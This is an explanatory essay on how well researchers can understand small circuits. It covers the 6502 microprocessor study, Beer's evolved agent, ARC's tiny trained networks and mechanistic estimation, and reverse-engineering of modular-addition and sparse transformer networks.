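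### A microprocessor as a test animal

When nobody knows how a circuit works, it is hard to tell whether a method for studying it has given the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore tested such methods on an old computer chip that engineers understand completely, the 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

Electrical engineering students learn the correct explanation of how the processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, an instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which store eight bits each. The part that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

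Another team had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) with nobody playing. They then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of the remaining transistors stopped none of the games.

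The same chip runs every game, and the games differ only in their programs, so it would be misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do. Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into the next column. Disabling it would stop any game that needs such an addition while starting up, but we would learn little about what the transistor does from knowing which games stopped. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells Lazebnik's joke about the same problem, in which an engineer would trace a radio's circuit diagram, while a biologist would snip a transistor out of each of a hundred radios and report a statistically significant buzzing.

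Other methods found plenty of structure, but it was seldom informative:

| Method | What it found | How this compares with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Tuning curves, which plot a transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | None of the five examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
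| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | The interactions are simple, yet the statistics look like a brain's |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but in Pitfall the method missed an obvious one |
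| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Matches with the clock and with the signal for reading or writing memory | The matches are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Full access to the chip's state was therefore not enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. They thought it would have helped to control exactly which code the chip was running, or to have methods that look for a hierarchy of parts. The most obvious help would have been a better theory, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

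The adder shows how much work a good hypothesis can save. A one-bit adder takes two digits and a carry from the previous column. Its sum is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and it passes on a carry if at least two are. There are only eight combinations of inputs, so someone who suspects that a group of transistors is an adder, and can control its inputs, can test the idea completely in eight trials.

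Other replies make similar suggestions. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience and machine learning, proposes disabling several parts of the chip at once, and recording from it only while the player tries to move left, to see how it turns that input into movement on the screen. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says a module-by-module description of the chip might satisfy an engineer, but doubts that the approach would carry over to the brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the study to ask whether examining the processor can reveal the processes behind behaviour at all.

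The study is good evidence that certain methods can produce convincing results without producing understanding. It is weaker evidence about what people can understand, because people already understood this chip. It also didn't test whether a determined engineer who had the wiring but had never heard of a processor could work out the design.

### Beer's evolved agent

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) gives the best explanation of an evolved mechanism among these cases. The agent is a simulated creature that moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It senses objects with seven rays that fan out above it, and each ray gives a stronger signal the closer the object is.

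Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, feed five interneurons, which also connect to one another and feed two motor neurons. Each neuron's state s changes according to

τ · ds/dt = −s + Σ w · σ(s′ + θ′) + I,

where τ and w are a timescale and a connection strength, as in the equations for the two alternating neurons. The sum covers the neurons that connect to this one, s′ and θ′ are the state and bias of each of them, σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and I is the input from a ray, if there is one. (The sensory neurons have one extra parameter.) Artificial evolution chose the parameters, and the best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

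The agent centres a falling object, moves back and forth beneath it a few times, and then either stays under it or moves away. Beer tested it with other shapes and found that it decides mostly by width, which is 30 units for circles and about 42 for diamonds.

To explain this behaviour, Beer calculated how the agent would eventually move if an object stayed fixed at each possible position. When the object is far away, the agent usually moves to centre it. When the object is closer, the agent would stop if the object were in a zone straight ahead and move away if it were in the surrounding zones.

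The neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots the object and turns back, which produces the scanning. With a circle, the last swing carries the agent into the halting zone, and its neurons have too little momentum left to carry it out again. A diamond is wider and blocks more rays, which makes the zones larger and moves them further up. The avoidance zones then push the agent away before it can settle.

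This account made a surprising prediction. The top of the halting zone is at a height of m·w/2, where w is now the object's width and m is the slope of one of the rays. As objects get wider, the zone rises until it reaches the point where the agent crosses beneath the object on an earlier swing. The agent should then get stuck there and catch the object. If that crossing happens at height h, catching should begin at a width of about

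w = 2(h + 13.6)/m,

where Beer obtained the 13.6 from the agent's behaviour with circles.

Beer already knew that the agent mistakenly caught some objects slightly narrower than a diamond. The account implied that it should also catch wider objects in two ranges. Tests confirmed that it caught objects with widths between about 48 and 54, and again from about 59 upwards. Objects that wide had never appeared during the agent's evolution.

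Beer also traced the behaviour to particular neurons. The halting zone exists because inhibition outweighs excitation when the middle five rays, or all seven, detect something. At the end of a successful catch, interneuron 12 inhibits interneuron 9, which has been driving the agent's last swing. Beer predicted that briefly cutting this connection at the right moment would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

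No neuron or group of neurons identifies circles on its own. If an object stops falling very close to the agent, the agent centres diamonds and avoids circles, the opposite of its normal behaviour. Someone who tested it only in that position would get its function backwards. The agent also has no clear moment of decision. When Beer swapped a circle for a diamond in mid-fall, the agent's commitment to a decision came and went until very late in the fall.

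In his commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark called the paper a "tour de force" and a sample of the understanding that this approach can realistically provide. The paper comes close to a full understanding of the agent's main behaviour, but takes 35 pages to explain 14 neurons. Beer acknowledges that nobody can picture or fully characterise the system, which has 16 dimensions, including the object's position. He relied on the agent using only a tiny fraction of its possible states.

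Beer analysed only the best agent from 14 runs of evolution, and didn't know how far the explanation would apply to the others. Fitzpatrick analysed another agent evolved with Beer's set-up in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*. Beer has since evolved agents for tasks that need short-term memory or selective attention, according to Binghamton University's *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*.

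### Designed and evolved mechanisms

Engineers design circuits they can understand because they could not design them otherwise. According to Thompson, they break a system into parts that make sense individually, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Evolution selects circuits only by whether the whole circuit works, so an evolved circuit need not have parts with separate functions.

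An evolved circuit can still be understandable. Beer explained an evolved network in detail, while Jonas and Kording's methods revealed almost nothing about how a designed chip worked. The chip had well-separated parts, but their experiments never isolated them. Thompson and Layzell did better partly because a high input happened to stop activity in two parts of their circuit, so they could study what happened when it resumed. Beer's network could not easily be divided into parts, so he separated the agent's long-run response to each position from the delay in reaching that response.

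Access to a circuit's workings also made a difference, although it couldn't replace a good hypothesis. Beer had the equations for every neuron, and nothing outside them could affect the agent. Thompson and Layzell could measure many signals in their chip, but measuring sometimes stopped the circuit from working, and they couldn't identify the quantity that mattered most. Living circuits such as the crab's stomatogastric ganglion pose the same problems, while an artificial network on a computer is more like Beer's agent.

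Thompson's circuit may also be stranger than most evolved circuits, because it evolved on one corner of one chip within a narrow range of temperatures. It could depend on any quirk that stayed the same throughout the run. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that circuits relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. Animals' neural circuits evolve under conditions closer to those of the proposed test, since they have to work in varied bodies and in changing weather.

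## Trained networks with two, four and sixteen neurons

Researchers can measure an artificial network exactly, so poor measurement can't explain a failure to understand it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and four neurons. ARC has also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, but has not managed to fully understand it.

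ARC studied small networks because it thinks researchers in its field have spent too much time partially understanding enormously complex models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. There are exceptions, such as work on networks that do modular addition.

### Finding the second-largest number

The family of networks that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 1, 5, 4, the right answer is the fourth position. People know what the networks are meant to compute because ARC chose the task, which a programmer could program in a few lines, but they have to work out how the networks compute it.

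Each network is recurrent and reads one number at a time. At each step its neurons' levels h change according to

new h = max(0, A·h + b·x),

where x is the number it has just read, A holds the strengths of the connections between neurons, and b holds the strengths of the connections from the input. All the neurons start at 0. After the last number the network computes C·h, which gives one output for each position, and its answer is the position with the largest output. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters. That makes 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

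ARC built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand. If its two neurons have levels u and v, then

new u = max(0, x − u + v)

new v = max(0, −x + u − v)

and the outputs are u − v for the first position and v − u for the second. On the inputs 2 and 1, the network works like this:

1. It reads 2. Neuron u goes to max(0, 2) = 2, and v goes to max(0, −2) = 0, so the state is (2, 0).
2. It reads 1. Neuron u goes to max(0, 1 − 2 + 0) = 0, and v goes to max(0, −1 + 2 − 0) = 1, so the state is (0, 1).
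3. The outputs are −1 and 1. The second is larger, so the network picks the second number, which is correct.

This always works because the network subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result. After the first number x₀, the difference u − v equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second number x₁, u is therefore x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and v is x₀ − x₁ if that is positive. The outputs are then exactly x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

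### Mechanistic estimates

Trained networks make mistakes, so ARC asks why a network's accuracy is as high as it is. ARC counts something as an explanation if it yields a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the network's performance deduced from its parameters. The usual alternative is random sampling, which involves running the network on many random inputs and counting how often it is right.

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, describe the difference between mechanistic estimation and sampling as one between deduction and induction. Suppose a network has twenty on-off inputs, which gives about a million combinations, and a crude argument suggests that its output is on half the time. Someone runs it on a hundred combinations and finds the output on every time. Sampling would suggest that it is nearly always on. A mechanistic estimator may use those hundred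 results, but may not assume that the other million resemble them, so its estimate only moves from 50 per cent to about 50.005 per cent. This restriction is meant to force a search for the reason the output is on. If the output really is always on, Neyman and colleagues believe that there is a short explanation, and an estimator that has it can give the right answer.

A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. For example, one could guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10 per cent of the time without looking at its weights. ARC judges the quality of estimates in two ways.

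One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computing. This is a hard standard for small networks because running them takes so little computing. The 16-neuron network needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications to process a sequence. Running a thousand random sequences takes about three million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a moment, and typically measures the accuracy to within 0.7 of a percentage point. A single estimate could also be close by luck, or because somebody had measured the answer and built it into the method. ARC therefore adds enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averages the method's squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

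The other way is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An outcome with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits, so ten coin tosses that all come up heads carry ten. An explanation's total is the surprise of any coincidences checked in making the explanation, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. ARC calls the understanding full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Roughly, if only one in 2ᵏ random networks would do as well, training supplied k bits.

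### The 10-parameter network

The trained two-neuron network is slightly worse than the hand-built one and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain this, ARC first rescaled the neurons. Doubling a neuron's level and halving the weights that lead out of it changes nothing, so it is possible to make both input weights 1 or −1 without affecting the behaviour. The trained network then has the same form as the hand-built one, with four adjustable strengths:

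new u = max(0, x − p·u + q·v)

new v = max(0, −x + r·u − s·v)

Here p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. In the hand-built network, all four equal 1.

Suppose the first number x₀ is positive. After the network reads it, u is x₀ and v is 0. After the second number, u is on if x₁ is more than p·x₀, and v is on if x₁ is less than r·x₀. There are three cases:

- If x₁ is above r·x₀, only u is on. The network picks the first number, which is right, because x₁ is then the larger.
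- If x₁ is below p·x₀, only v is on. The network picks the second number, which is also right.
- If x₁ is in between, both neurons are on, and the answer depends on the exact weights.

Three similar cases cover a negative x₀, so the possible inputs fall into six pieces. In each piece, the second output minus the first is a linear expression, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive. In the two middle pieces, where x₀ and x₁ are close together, the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. ARC found that they agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

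The error rate follows from this. If each pair of inputs is a point on a plane, the network should switch its answer at the line x₀ = x₁, but it switches at a line tilted from that one by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It makes mistakes in the two thin wedges between these lines, one in each middle piece, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full circle's 2π. The inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, so every direction on the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

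ARC's surprise tally for the explanation is short:

| What had to be checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 connections between neurons is stronger or weaker than 1 | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the 4 outer pieces | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 middle pieces | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains afterwards. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to bring a₀ and a₁ together in both middle pieces. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

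The total is slightly too high. The four comparisons in the outer pieces should add no bits, because they already follow from which connections are stronger than 1, and one more bit can be removed because the two neurons' names can be swapped. That leaves about 35 bits. A lower total only helps ARC's conclusion, but the difference shows that the score depends on how cleverly someone writes the explanation. The amount of optimisation, which the total is compared with, is even less certain, because ARC judged it to be plausible without measuring it.

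### Why four neurons are already harder

The method for two neurons was close to brute force, since it went through the linear pieces one by one. This can't work for much larger networks or many more steps. Each piece corresponds to a pattern of which neurons are on at which step. Two neurons and two steps allow 16 patterns, of which six occur, while four neurons and three steps allow 4,096, and sixteen neurons and ten steps allow about 10⁴⁸. Most patterns never occur in practice, but ARC expects the number that do to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

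Surprise accounting penalises brute force for this reason. If each of the 432 parameters is a 32-bit number, the whole network takes up 13,824 bits, and training can't have supplied more bits of selection than that. An explanation that used even one bit per piece would exceed this limit after about 14,000 pieces. Checking every piece would also take far longer than sampling.

The four-neuron network has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every piece. In the hand-built two-neuron network, a symmetry saves work because reversing the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping u and v, so three of the cases are mirror images of the other three. In the four-neuron network the symmetries are inexact, and an estimate that relies on more of them takes less work but is less accurate.

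ARC produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation. Both roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, "although this is less clear". ARC also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent. This is good evidence of understanding, because ARC improved the network on purpose.

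### Five neurons out of sixteen

The network with 16 neurons reads ten numbers and picks the right position 95.3 per cent of the time. Checking its pieces is hopeless, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. It began with two, numbered 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the others. After rescaling, they approximately follow the rules

new N₂ = N₂ + N₄

new N₄ = max(0, x − N₂ − N₄).

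Together these keep track of the largest number so far. N₂ holds the largest number before the latest one (or 0 if none was positive), and N₄ holds the amount by which the latest number beats it. Their sum is the current record. Two more neurons compare the latest number with these:

new N₆ = max(0, N₂ − x)

new N₇ = max(0, N₂ + N₄ − x).

N₇ is how far the latest number falls short of the record. N₆ is how far it would fall short if the number just before it had never appeared. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, 4, the levels are:

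| Number read | N₂ | N₄ | N₆ | N₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, N₇ is 1, so 4 isn't the largest number. N₆ is 0, so no number except 5 is larger than 4. This makes 4 the second-largest.

ARC calls the quantity behind N₆ a leave-one-out maximum, the largest number when one position is ignored. A fifth neuron, N₁, combines the other four to do the same for the number two places before the latest.

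ARC then extended the idea in a hand-built network, which uses 22 neurons to form leave-one-out maxima for all ten positions and gets 99 per cent of sequences right. So the idea is a good way to solve the problem, but the trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of this design.

ARC couldn't get much further. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, with no small group that can be studied alone. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The rules for the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that build on the others. None of this produced an adequate estimate of the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy, which ARC considers the decisive failure. It issued an open challenge to estimate the accuracy from the network's weights as efficiently as sampling does, and said that success on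 most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough.

### What readers found

ARC also posted the work on the forum LessWrong, where some readers tried to explain the 16-neuron network themselves. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula that accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in their activity, though nearer 95 per cent in some cases. The formula combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour and had not looked at much of the rest of the network.

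When Martin Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, so interference from the other eight numbers seems to cause its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy. Keane also found that the network's state moves along a spiral with each step, and that the output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest, and stops the network from confusing the two.

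Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who wrote the post, asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Hilton thought Keane was getting close.

Keane's next idea relied on the fact that once a large number has arrived, the pattern of which neurons are on at each later step is quite stable. With the pattern fixed, each step is multiplication by a matrix, and multiplying the matrices together gives a single linear rule for the rest of the sequence. Each combination of positions for the two largest numbers has its own rule. With ten positions there are 90 combinations, which is far more manageable than an exponential number of pieces. The rules also showed that the network's response tends to grow over time when the second-largest number comes first, and mostly fades or holds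 steady when the largest comes first. But Keane wasn't sure that this was what Hilton had asked for.

These attempts make understanding the network look less hopeless than ARC's account does. A few people working in their spare time found regularities that ARC hadn't reported, and nobody has shown that the remaining difficulties are permanent. The attempts also weaken the argument that ARC overlooked an easy explanation.

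### Estimates that beat sampling

ARC now spends less of its time on networks like these and more on a general method for producing mechanistic estimates. It has made the most progress with networks whose weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, consider networks without feedback, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next, and estimate a given network's average output over random inputs without running any of them. Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network:

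1. Start with the inputs' averages and with how they vary together, both of which are known exactly.
2. At each set of weights, use algebra to work out the same statistics for the weighted totals.
3. Where the network turns negative totals into zero, approximate the effect with the first few terms of a series.
4. Repeat until the output, and read off its average.

More precise versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method works well in wide layers because each neuron there adds up many small contributions, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve closely.

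In networks with layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. The advantage was greatest for rare events. With the computation needed to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated the chance of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 per cent. That many samples would probably include no such event. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar successes on other random problems, including counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem.

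This is progress on estimation, but it doesn't yet help with the 16-neuron network, which is narrow, recurrent and trained. Wu and colleagues don't know whether their approach can match sampling for narrow random networks, and they expect trained ones to require information about how training shaped the weights. They used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights. *Competing with sampling* mentions some progress on trained networks with two layers.

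In 2026 ARC also set up a contest with the company AIcrowd to find better methods for random networks. ARC chose random networks because good estimates for trained ones are hard to design "even for tiny models", and it encouraged entrants to use AI systems as much as they liked. Many of the early entries seemed to come from people using them, and the best mostly combined ARC's own method with a trained network that refined its estimates. The second phase, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, raised the network size to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and set a deadline of 17 October 2026.

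When an estimate that suits random networks fails on a particular network, ARC assumes that the network has some structure that explains the failure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account that ARC published in 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that ARC had no fully understood, non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. The researcher wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

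### Whether understanding requires a number

The best argument for requiring a numerical estimate is that the gaps in a verbal explanation are easy to miss without one. A few neurons in the 16-neuron network help find the second-largest number by computing leave-one-out maxima, but describing the whole network that way would leave most of its mistakes unexplained. ARC's hand-built network, which does work that way, gets 1 per cent of sequences wrong, while the trained network gets 4.7 per cent wrong.

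Scientists in other fields also hold explanations to this standard. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives the example of simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of a table when a simple analysis predicts that they will spread out evenly. It argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, by an outside reader, supports the standard because it gives interpretability research a clear goal, whereas earlier goals were phrases such as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

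But a good explanation doesn't always yield an accuracy figure. Beer's account of his simulated creature was convincing because its predictions about new situations came true, and he found the success rate simply by running trials. An accuracy figure is a single average over one choice of inputs, so someone could get that figure right and still be unable to make predictions like Beer's.

A method can also meet ARC's standard without anyone understanding the network. Neyman and colleagues say they aren't looking for human understanding. They expect most networks to contain structures too complicated for people to follow, and would accept an explanation as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it to make good estimates. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* likewise distinguishes mechanistic estimation from trying to understand what neurons represent. Success of this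 kind would be useful for AI safety, but it wouldn't show whether people can understand a small circuit.

The comparison with sampling also oddly depends in part on how long a network takes to run. If every step of the 16-neuron network took a thousand times as long for some irrelevant reason, so would sampling, and an explanation that had failed the test might pass it without having improved. Surprise accounting avoids this problem but needs a figure for the amount of optimisation, which is hard to obtain. ARC also has working rules for what counts as "mechanistic" but no clear definition.

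A number is therefore a good way to check a claim that an explanation is complete, but a poor definition of understanding. The 16-neuron network isn't fully understood whether or not a number is required, because too much of the explanation is missing. ARC has a clear verbal account of five neurons, and readers have added partial descriptions of how the whole network behaves, but Keane's experiments suggest that the network needs nearly all its neurons.

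## Small trained networks whose algorithm has been recovered

ARC's 16-neuron network has only 432 parameters, and nobody can yet explain what most of them do. Researchers have had more success with some networks hundreds of times larger. The best-known example has roughly 225,000 parameters and adds whole numbers.

### Addition on a circle

The network adds numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37.

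Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the explanation in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these sums but got the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does this at several frequencies. At a frequency of 14, for example, the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle 14 times, so the number n is 14n/113 of a turn from the start. In their account, the network adds 100 and 50 at this frequency as follows:

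1. Ignoring complete turns, 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640. The number 50 becomes 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940.
2. The network combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. The cosine is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. They belong to an angle of 66/113 of a turn.
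3. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the answer's own angle. The number 37 is also at 66/113 of a turn, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

With frequency 14 alone, some wrong answers score nearly as well as the correct answer, 37. Going from 37 to 45 adds 112/113 of a turn, so 45 lands next to 37 and scores 0.998. The network separates them better by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score only 1.4.

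This account passed some demanding tests. Waves at the five frequencies reproduce the network's final weights to within 0.55 per cent. Removing those frequencies made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others improved its performance slightly. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with scores from the formula, its loss (a measure of error) on unseen sums fell by about 80 per cent, which suggests that the parts the formula leaves out are mostly noise.

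The explanation also showed why the network improved so suddenly. The circular mechanism had already been growing steadily, and performance jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the same circles in networks trained on modular addition, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven such studies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

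### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. But although they knew the inputs and outputs of the network's main layer of 512 neurons, they had not explained how the neurons turned one into the other.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then reported that very similar networks add differently. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

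This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, which has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still produce weak scores. The network compensates with several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three.

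Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles and compared the network's outputs with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Some of their other networks used neither method.

That left the question of how neurons double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for the Pizza networks. Each neuron measures how far the midpoint lies in one particular direction, φ, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It then pushes the answer in the direction 2φ. With many neurons spread evenly around the circle, their total is close to an integral with a simple value:

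∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) · cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2θ − γ)

Here θ is the midpoint's direction, γ is the angle of a possible answer, and the integral runs once around the circle. The score is highest when γ equals 2θ, the right answer. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues checked this on another 150 networks. They could also bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of numbers.

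It is now doubtful that the Clock exists outside theory. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the neurons at each frequency received almost nothing except the midpoint's position. They concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single algorithm, related to an old method of identifying a number from its remainders.

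The original claim of full understanding was therefore premature. Every revision has kept the general idea that the network represents numbers as points on circles at a few frequencies and computes a score that peaks at the right sum. But two years later, researchers were still revising their account of how the network gets from the circles to the score, even though they could inspect the whole network and had chosen its task.

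### Turning explanations into proofs

Requiring a proof is one way to catch gaps like these. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it is attending to.

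Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, but that takes no understanding. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs every sequence) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
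| The division into attending and copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the weights never match the explanation exactly. A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, including that small errors in different parts of the network all shift the result in the same direction. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method. ARC's mechanistic estimates only have to be close to the true accuracy, so they can avoid this worst-case assumption.

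An explanation that missed something essential would usually guarantee nothing, so a guarantee of 70 per cent supports the explanation, even for networks that are almost always right. The method has also exposed incomplete explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) showed that this and a later account had missed much of the networks' internal structure, and proposed a fuller explanation. Proofs based on this explanation succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out not to work in the proposed way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

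### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models.

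The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

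The circuit for closing quotations has 12 components and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first signal to find where the quotation began and copies the second signal to the end, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

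Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient by holding every other component at its average activity, and the models could still do the tasks. To test whether the circuits were necessary, they held only the circuits' components at their averages, and performance became much worse.

Their explanation of another circuit led to correct predictions, as Beer's account of the simulated creature had. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close the list with only one bracket. This happened in the sparse model and also in ordinary models of similar ability. Stray opening brackets in a comment before the list also caused the sparse model to make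 mistakes, as expected.

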